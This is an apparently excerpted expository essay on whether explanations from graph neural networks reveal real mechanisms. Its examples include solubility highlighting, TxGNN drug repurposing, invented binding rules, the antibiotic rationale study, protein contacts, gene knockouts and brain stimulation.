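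Musiał and colleagues asked people with at least a master's degree in chemistry to judge explanations of solubility. For each of 19 compounds, the chemists saw nine versions with about half the atoms highlighted and chose the one that best showed which atoms make the compound more soluble. One version highlighted random atoms and another highlighted random fragments. SEAL's version received the most votes for 14 of the 19 compounds.

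The random fragments are a useful control because chemists might prefer any highlighting that follows the boundaries of chemical groups. But the chemists were judging solubility, not what the GNN had used, so their votes measure plausibility. SEAL also explains its own predictions, while the other methods explained an ordinary GNN that predicted solubility somewhat more accurately (an average error of 0.41, against 0.47 for SEAL). We therefore cannot tell from the votes which method described its model more faithfully.

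### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

Experts can like an explanation that isn't useful. To test this, researchers have to give experts a decision with a known right answer and compare the experts' performance with and without the explanation.

In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) asked domain experts to judge predictions from TxGNN, a GNN that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. TxGNN uses a graph of medical knowledge with about 8 million edges, and explains a prediction by showing paths from the drug to the disease through genes, symptoms and other diseases. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct.

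Seeing the paths raised the experts' accuracy by 46% (*p* = 0.04) and their confidence by 49%, but they took longer to decide. Of the 12 experts, 11 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. The accuracy result is more informative than these opinions, but three-quarters of the predictions were correct, so experts could improve their accuracy just by accepting more of them. Suppose an expert who sees no explanation accepts half of the predictions at random, and is therefore right 50% of the time. If a persuasive but uninformative explanation leads the same expert to accept 90% at random, accuracy rises to 70%, a relative improvement of 40% without any better ability to tell good predictions from bad ones.

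Huang and colleagues found that TxGNN's paths made experts more confident in correct predictions. The experts may well have learned something from the paths, but paths that were merely persuasive could also have raised their confidence. The four wrong predictions matter most, because a helpful explanation should make experts less willing to accept them. With only four such predictions and 12 experts, an effect would be hard to measure. A larger study could use equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions and score them separately. It could also show some experts paths from a different prediction, to check whether any medical-looking path has the same effect.

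### Why recognition is weak evidence

According to the review *Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry*, the strongest explanations should be those that agree with established chemical reasoning, so a solubility model should highlight features such as polarity and hydrogen bonding. This is sensible for a well-understood property, because a chemist would have good reason to distrust a solubility model that ignored polarity.

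Bajorath (2024), in *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design*, objects to treating the features that determine a prediction as a chemical or biological interpretation. A model reaches its decisions statistically, so the features may make no sense to a chemist even when the explanation method has identified them correctly. Features that look familiar to a chemist can also mislead. GNNs given graphs of drugs in contact with proteins predicted binding strength fairly accurately, and researchers concluded that the models had learned the drug-protein interactions. Later tests showed that the predictions depended largely on similar drugs memorized from the training data.

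The value of recognition depends on how often experts would also recognise a wrong subgraph:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{recognised})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{recognised})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{recognised}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{recognised}\mid\text{wrong})} .$$

Suppose neuroscientists find 40% of wrong subgraphs plausible. If the true mechanism is already well known, they might find 80% of correct subgraphs plausible, so their approval doubles the odds that a subgraph is correct. If the true mechanism is new, they might find only 20% of correct subgraphs plausible, so their approval halves the odds. Expert approval therefore works worst for new mechanisms, which are what researchers hope to discover with these methods.

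Experts can also find a reason for a prediction after seeing it. TxGNN ranked the sleeping drug zolpidem first for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare developmental disorder. Huang and colleagues note that a sedative at first seemed a poor choice for patients with underactive brains. They then cite reports that zolpidem can temporarily stimulate some people with brain injuries, and conclude that the explanation agrees with the medical evidence. The prediction may be right, but if TxGNN had predicted that these patients should avoid zolpidem, the drug's sedative effect would have seemed to confirm that too.

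Expert knowledge is often more decisive against a subgraph than for it. For example, if a neuroscientist sees that the selected edges are the ones head movement usually strengthens, they have a specific alternative explanation that they can test with other data.

### Predictions made in advance

Scientists always use background knowledge, and ignoring it would be irrational. Experts can largely avoid the problem of after-the-fact reasons by writing down what they expect before they see the subgraph. Suppose a cancer biologist names 20 of the 6,888 genes in advance, and the classifier then selects 100. A random selection of 100 genes would include at least three of the 20 only about 0.3% of the time. If the biologist looked at the selected genes first, nobody could calculate such a probability, because nobody knows how many other genes would have seemed just as convincing.

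A database can serve the same purpose. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* compares a GNN's explanations with 464 curated descriptions of how drugs act on diseases, although its researchers had to adapt some of these to fit their graph. Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, used 3D structures of drugs bound to proteins. Different explanation methods agreed only modestly on which atoms were important, but in one protein family, up to 76% of the atoms they agreed on lay within 2 Å of the binding pocket. That distance doesn't depend on chemists' opinions, though an atom can touch a protein without contributing much to the binding.

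Even a match with a standard fixed in advance can be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner also studied PTR1, an enzyme of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. The top fragment contained a known binding structure in 18 of 23 test molecules (78%), the most possible with these fragments, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Yet no model predicted potency with a lower squared error than a constant guess, although the predictions rose somewhat with the true values. The match may be good because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the size of the input, and larger fragments have larger inputs in this encoding. The method may therefore favour large ring systems whatever the GNN has learned. Training the same GNN on shuffled potencies would test this. A similar control, using randomly wired networks, showed that known disease genes can stand out without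 the right pathways.

If a method passes such a control, its success with known structures is also some reason to take its unfamiliar selections seriously, just as a laboratory test is more credible on new samples after it has detected known ones. This holds only if the unfamiliar structures are similar to the known ones. Scientists tend to discover large effects first, so a method that reliably finds those may still be unreliable for the weaker effects that remain.

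## What evidence links a selected subgraph to a mechanism?

Known structures can test an explanation method only on mechanisms scientists have already worked out. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues avoided this limit in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) by inventing the mechanisms. They wrote 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to an imaginary protein, such as "contains a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group", and used each rule to label real molecules from a public database. They trained GNNs on the labels and checked whether Integrated Gradients gave the highest scores to the atoms in the rule.

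### An invented binding rule

The B-XAIC benchmark later took a similar approach, but McCloskey and colleagues also designed new molecules to find out what their GNNs had learned. They balanced each dataset to make shortcuts less likely. For the fluorine and carbonyl rule, they used 1,200 molecules with both groups, 1,200 with only fluorine, 1,200 with only a carbonyl and 1,200 with neither.

Even so, the explanations were often poor for GNNs that predicted the labels almost perfectly. The table shows results for some of the rules and two types of GNN. The label AUC measures how well the GNN predicts the labels of held-out molecules, and the atom AUC measures how well the scores pick out the atoms in the rule.

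| Molecules "bind" if they have | Graph convolution: label AUC | Graph convolution: atom AUC | Message passing: label AUC | Message passing: atom AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Fluorine and a carbonyl | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| A primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

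If a molecule had several correct answers, such as two phenyl rings, the researchers scored against the one that matched best. Guessing would therefore often score somewhat above 0.5, so an atom AUC of 0.6 is very poor.

Either Integrated Gradients was scoring atoms incorrectly or the GNNs had learned something other than the rules. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues looked for atoms that scored highly but should have been irrelevant, then changed them. One molecule had the amine, ether and phenyl ring that its rule required, and the GNN gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. But some ring atoms outside the rule also had high scores. When the researchers altered those atoms and put an extra carbon between them and the amine, the predicted probability fell to 0.20, even though the new molecule still satisfied the rule.

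They found at least one such molecule for every rule whose atom AUC was not high. These molecules show that the GNNs had not learned the rules exactly. They are weaker evidence that the scores identified the right atoms, because we would also need to know how often equally small changes to other atoms fool the same GNN. A low atom AUC does not by itself show that a GNN failed to learn its rule, since in the WOMBAT tests Integrated Gradients could misplace importance even when a GNN followed its rule perfectly.

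### Checking a hypothesis before going to the laboratory

McCloskey and colleagues then applied the test to a real protein, the adrenaline receptor ADRB2. One hypothesis is that drugs bind to it through a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain that ends in a positively charged nitrogen. The team relabelled a collection of molecules used in research on this receptor according to whether they fit the hypothesis, which gave 934 positives and 14,290 negatives.

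The GNN's predictions for held-out molecules had a perfect AUC of 1.0, but its atom AUC was 0.11, far below chance. Only the charged nitrogen in the pattern had consistently high scores. This is consistent with the low atom AUC, since ranking one of the pattern's nine atoms first and the other eight last would give 1/9, or 0.11. When the researchers changed a molecule slightly so that it no longer fitted the pattern, the GNN's predicted probability of binding fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

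If nearly every molecule in the collection that contains the charged nitrogen also contains the rest of the pattern, a GNN that detects only the nitrogen will classify nearly all molecules correctly, including held-out ones.

This test shows that a GNN of this type, trained on these molecules, would probably not reveal the hypothesised mechanism for ADRB2 even if the hypothesis were true. It does not show whether the hypothesis is true, since the labels came from the hypothesis and not from measurements of binding. *Explainable graph neural networks for organic cages* describes the procedure as a "sanity check" on whether a GNN can learn a hypothesised mechanism. The check requires few resources, so it makes sense to do it before synthesising any compounds. If the GNN fails, the researcher needs more varied molecules or a simpler model. The hypothesis still needs laboratory testing if the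 GNN passes.

### From a substructure to a class of antibiotics

Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) summarises a study that included laboratory experiments. Felix Wong, James Collins and their colleagues searched for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis.

1. They tested 39,312 compounds on *S. aureus* to see which ones stopped its growth, and on three types of human cell to see which ones were toxic.
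2. They trained GNNs on the results and predicted the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.
3. They kept compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and suitable properties for a medicine. This left 3,646, about one in 3,300.
4. For 380 of these, they searched for a "rationale", a piece of the molecule that accounts for much of the GNN's score. The search repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and scores what is left.
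5. They tested compounds from this group in the laboratory and concentrated on one rationale that two promising compounds shared.

Both compounds worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). Compound 1 also reduced the amount of MRSA in two mouse models, including one of a difficult-to-treat thigh infection.

The rationale grouped high-scoring molecules by a shared substructure, which suggested a class of compounds that chemists could compare and improve instead of many separate leads. The search is essentially a sufficiency test because it checks whether a fragment gets a high score on its own, and the GNN may respond oddly to fragments. Laboratory tests reduce this concern, because a rationale that came from an odd response would be unlikely to lead to active compounds often.

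The mouse experiments are strong evidence that compound 1 works, but they tested the whole compound, so they do not show that the rationale is the part responsible. Wong and colleagues found that their approach greatly increased the rate of true discoveries, although it also included the GNNs' scores and several filters. To show that the rationale itself contributed, a researcher has to compare compounds that have similar scores but differ in whether they contain it.

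The most direct evidence would come from testing close relatives of compound 1. Suppose compound 1 stops the bacteria from growing at 2 micrograms per millilitre. Chemists make one version with a small change inside the rationale and several with changes of similar size elsewhere. If the first version takes 64 micrograms per millilitre and the others take 2 to 4, the rationale is necessary for the compound's full activity. This wouldn't show what the rationale does, because the change might weaken the compound's effect on its target or make it harder for the compound to reach that target.

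### How the compounds act on bacteria

The two compounds work by disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. Bacteria use this gradient for many essential functions, including making ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy. The gradient also contributes to a store of energy called the proton motive force. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says the team has "pretty strong evidence" that this class of compounds selectively dissipates the bacteria's proton motive force.

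That knowledge came from experiments on bacteria. The GNN could not have supplied it, because the training labels recorded only whether the bacteria grew. A compound that destroys the gradient gets the same label as one that stops the bacteria from building their cell walls. Wong and Collins describe the models as "mechanism agnostic" and note that the models use no data on the molecules a compound binds to. The rationale is only the drug's part in a mechanism that also involves the membrane and the protons.

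Some later descriptions of this research blur the distinction. Collins's laboratory had earlier used a GNN to discover halicin, another antibiotic that appears to act on the same gradient. *AI-Driven Plant-Derived Anti-Infectives*, a review, says that explainable AI revealed halicin's mechanism and that such methods can identify which fragment of a compound is "indispensable". It names the decisive fragment as a nitrothiophene ring, but halicin contains a nitrothiazole ring and no thiophene. Showing that a fragment is indispensable also requires making the compound without it and testing it, which a heat map cannot replace.

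*From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* more accurately reports that researchers had little mechanistic explanation for halicin when the model selected it, and that experiments on several pathogens and infected mice made the discovery credible. Finding a useful drug therefore did not require an explanation, though one can still save work by suggesting which compounds to make next.

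In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, a later project from the same group, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) designed compounds that were in no existing library. In one approach, they started with chemical fragments, using models to screen more than ten million for predicted activity against *S. aureus* or the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, and then built larger molecules from the promising ones. In the other, the models generated whole molecules without a starting fragment. The team synthesised 24 compounds, and the work produced leads that were effective in animals and had different mechanisms of action.

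Building new molecules around a fragment is a stricter test than highlighting the fragment in an existing molecule, because the prediction can fail in the laboratory. Krishnan and colleagues also found that structural relatives of the compounds in both lead classes killed or inhibited bacteria, which supports the idea that the compounds in each class share something important. But showing that the shared structure is necessary requires testing relatives that lack it.

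### Do the highlighted atoms touch the protein?

When a drug acts on a known protein, researchers can compare an explanation with the structure of the two bound together. Mahindran and colleagues did this for two protein families, kinases and G-protein-coupled receptors. They trained GNNs to predict how strongly drugs bind and explained the predictions with four gradient-based methods. They selected an atom if all four ranked it in the top half of the drug's atoms. They measured distances in 759 experimentally determined structures for kinases and 161 for receptors.

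| Distance from the binding pocket | Kinases: share of drug atoms within this distance that all four methods selected | Receptors: the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Å | 76% | 33% |
| 3 Å | 15% | 15% |
| 4 Å | 13% | 11% |

The 76% figure means that the methods selected 76% of the drug atoms within 2 Å of the pocket, not that 76% of the selected atoms were that close. The second reading is ruled out because the reported percentages fall as the distance grows, and the share of selected atoms within a given distance could not fall.

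Mahindran and colleagues describe 4 Å as the usual limit for a direct contact, and at that distance there is little sign that the methods favoured atoms near the protein. There is no figure for randomly chosen atoms, but one can be roughly estimated from how much the methods agreed. On average, about 15% of the atoms selected by at least one method were selected by all four. Each method selected half of a drug's atoms, so together they selected between half and all of them. The atoms selected by all four were therefore roughly 8% to 16% of a typical drug, and the 11% to 13% for atoms within 4 Å falls inside that range.

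The result at 2 Å is more impressive, but it may depend on a few atoms, because unbonded atoms are rarely that close unless one of them is a hydrogen. The selected atoms also tended to lie near the edge of the drug. Atoms at the edge are more likely to touch the protein whatever the GNN has learned, so random atoms from the edge would make a better comparison than random atoms from the whole drug.

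The GNNs may not have learned much about binding. They processed the drug and the protein as two separate graphs and had no information about how one fits into the other. Their predictions correlated at 0.82 with measured binding strength when the test drugs and receptors were familiar from training, but at 0.37 when the receptors were new. The GNNs may therefore have relied partly on memorised drugs, like the binding models mentioned earlier. Mahindran and colleagues acknowledge that familiar test data were not ideal for this purpose, but say they used them because the GNNs performed too poorly on the harder tests.

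Scantlebury, Vost and colleagues (2023), in *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, tried to prevent this shortcut. Their GNN, PointVS, receives the three-dimensional positions of the atoms in both the drug and the protein, with edges between the two. They removed training examples in which the drug or protein closely resembled one in the test set, leaving 14,555 of the 19,157 structures with known binding strengths. They then looked for important edges, for example by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the output changed. These edges agreed well with the contacts that a separate, distance-based program found, while edges from the other models they examined did not.

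Scantlebury and colleagues call their results "definitive proof" that PointVS had learned to identify some important binding interactions. PointVS's agreement with the program they compared it with is good evidence that it uses the place where drug and protein meet, and not only the kind of drug. But the agreement doesn't show that the interactions are important, because the comparison program judges contacts by distance and does not measure how much each one strengthens the binding. They also used the highlighted regions to extend small molecules and got better docking scores, but these scores are themselves computed estimates of binding.

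### Touching a protein and binding to it

A drug atom can touch a protein without helping to hold the drug in place, because it may only trade a hydrogen bond with the surrounding water for an equally strong one with the protein. An atom that doesn't touch the protein can matter a great deal if it keeps the rest of the drug in the right shape. Measuring binding after altering the atom distinguishes these cases, which measuring distances does not.

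Chemists measure binding by the dissociation constant *K<sub>d</sub>*, the concentration of unbound drug at which half of the protein molecules are occupied. A lower value means tighter binding. If altering an atom changes the constant from *K<sub>d</sub>* to *K<sub>d</sub>*′, the change in binding energy is

$$\Delta\Delta G = RT\,\ln\frac{K_d'}{K_d},$$

where *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. Suppose a drug has a *K<sub>d</sub>* of 10 nanomolar and a chemist replaces one highlighted atom with another of similar size. If *K<sub>d</sub>* rises to 200, the alteration has cost about 1.8 kilocalories per mole, and the atom matters for binding. If it stays at 10, the atom contributed no more than its replacement does, however close it is to the protein.

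A rise to 200 still doesn't show that the atom works through the contact seen in the structure, since replacing it might have changed the drug's shape. Researchers can test the contact by altering the protein too. Suppose that replacing the amino acid opposite the atom also raises *K<sub>d</sub>* from 10 to 200. If the two changes act independently, making both should multiply *K<sub>d</sub>* by 20 twice, raising it to 4,000. If each change weakens binding by breaking the same contact, *K<sub>d</sub>* should stay close to 200 when both are made, because either change alone already breaks the contact.

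### Why deleting an edge from the data is not an experiment

Chemists can do these experiments because a molecular graph lists the parts of a compound. If a researcher replaces an atom in the graph, the new graph often matches a real compound that someone may be able to make. The graph of a patient's brain or tumour is a set of measurements, so editing it changes the classifier's input but not the patient.

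Some edits to a brain network even produce data that no brain could produce. Suppose the signals from regions A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do those from B and C. Then A and C must also be correlated, because

$$r_{AC}\;\ge\; r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)} = 0.81-0.19 = 0.62 .$$

Deleting the edge between A and C while keeping the other two gives the classifier a combination of correlations that no three real signals could have. In a living brain, anything that removed the correlation between A and C would also have to change at least one of the other two.

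The same problem affects "virtual knockouts", in which a researcher sets a gene's activity to zero in the data. In the earlier tumour example, gene D makes cancer spread and also switches on gene E. Gene E has no effect on spread, but it is the only gene the classifier uses. The table shows what happens in a tumour where both genes are active.

| Gene | Prediction after setting it to zero in the data | Prediction after switching it off in the tumour and measuring again | Tumour's real tendency to spread |
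|---|---|---|---|
| D | No change | Changes to "no metastasis", because E falls too | Falls |
| E | Changes to "no metastasis" | Changes to "no metastasis" | No change |

Editing the data makes D look irrelevant because the edit holds E fixed, but E is not fixed in the tumour, and D is the only one of the two worth targeting. The classifier cannot provide the last column, even if researchers measure every gene again after the experiment.

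### Switching off genes

Biologists can test a gene's role by disabling it, reducing its activity or making cells produce more of its protein. The P-NET study, for example, followed up its ranking of genes in prostate cancer with laboratory experiments on *MDM4*. Such an experiment can give much better evidence about a gene's role than a high importance score. But it does not test the rest of the subgraph, including the pathways and connections through which the gene got its score.

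Testing an edge takes more than one experiment. Suppose a selected subgraph contains the link from D to E, and researchers want to know whether D spreads the cancer by switching on E. They first disable D and find that E falls and the tumours spread less, as the hypothesis predicts. They then disable D while switching E on artificially. If D works through E, the tumours should spread again. In this example they do not, so the link from D to E is real but plays no part in the disease. Finding no effect from disabling E alone would support the same conclusion.

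A fair test also needs comparison genes that the classifier did not select, as the laboratory equivalent of a null network. Many genes are necessary for cells to grow at all. If disabling a random gene slows the growth of cancer cells 10% of the time, a researcher who tests 20 selected genes should expect two successes even if the selection was no better than random. The comparison genes should be as active as the selected ones, and as well connected if the method tends to select genes with many links.

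A gene can be part of the mechanism even if disabling it has no effect, because another gene may take over, and then neither looks important when disabled alone. Experiments on cells in a dish can show whether a gene affects growth, but not whether it helps a tumour reach the lungs, so a claim about metastasis needs experiments in animals.

The review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* points out that GNNExplainer's objective does not account for biological plausibility, so the method can select "statistically important but mechanistically implausible edges". Discarding these edges to save laboratory time would make the subgraph easier to believe, but it would add no support for the remaining edges and could remove a real discovery.

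Patient records can provide a check outside the laboratory, but usually without an intervention. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* describes a study of Alzheimer's disease in which a network method was used to identify two existing drugs as candidates, the antibiotic doxycycline and the blood pressure drug irbesartan. Researchers then used a large set of patient data to check whether people prescribed these drugs developed the disease less often. This check is more informative than another round of cross-validation because it uses new data and real outcomes. But doctors do not prescribe drugs at random. People who take irbesartan have high blood pressure and see a doctor regularly, and either could be related to their risk of dementia or to whether it is diagnosed.

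A randomised trial would remove that problem and could show that the drug works, but it would still be indirect evidence about the selected subgraph, because most drugs affect more than one protein. To support the path in the network, researchers would need to show that the drug changes the proteins on the path and that the drug stops working when they block that change.

### Stimulating and damaging brain regions

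In the brain, the closest equivalents are stimulation and lesions. Doctors can stimulate regions near the surface with magnetic pulses from outside the head, and deeper ones with implanted electrodes. Strokes and injuries show what happens when a region stops working. The autism and schizophrenia studies described earlier did not stimulate the regions their classifiers selected.

To test such a region, researchers could randomly assign patients to stimulation of that region, stimulation of an unselected region, or sham stimulation that feels similar but has no effect on the brain. The unselected region is as important a control as the sham, because stimulating almost any well-connected region might change symptoms somewhat, just as almost any large set of genes predicts survival in breast cancer. If symptoms improve only with stimulation of the selected region, the classifier has identified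 something that a random choice would have missed.

Even this result would not show that the region helped cause the disorder. Stimulation might ease symptoms by strengthening a healthy region that compensates for a problem elsewhere. If a lesion in a region produces a symptom in someone who was previously well, the region is necessary for some normal function, but another patient with the same symptom may have nothing wrong there. Strokes also follow blood vessels rather than atlas boundaries, and often damage several regions and the fibres between them.

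Edges are harder still to test. In the schizophrenia study, each of the 264 regions had 263 possible edges, and the lists of the most stable edges usually included only one or two for any region. Stimulating a region can affect any of its connections. To attribute an improvement to one edge, researchers would have to measure the signal at the edge's other end during stimulation, find that patients improved when it changed, and show that blocking the change also blocked the improvement. The last step is often possible in animals, where experimenters can silence a chosen set of nerve fibres, but the available animals do not have a diagnosis of autism or schizophrenia, and the step is seldom possible in people.
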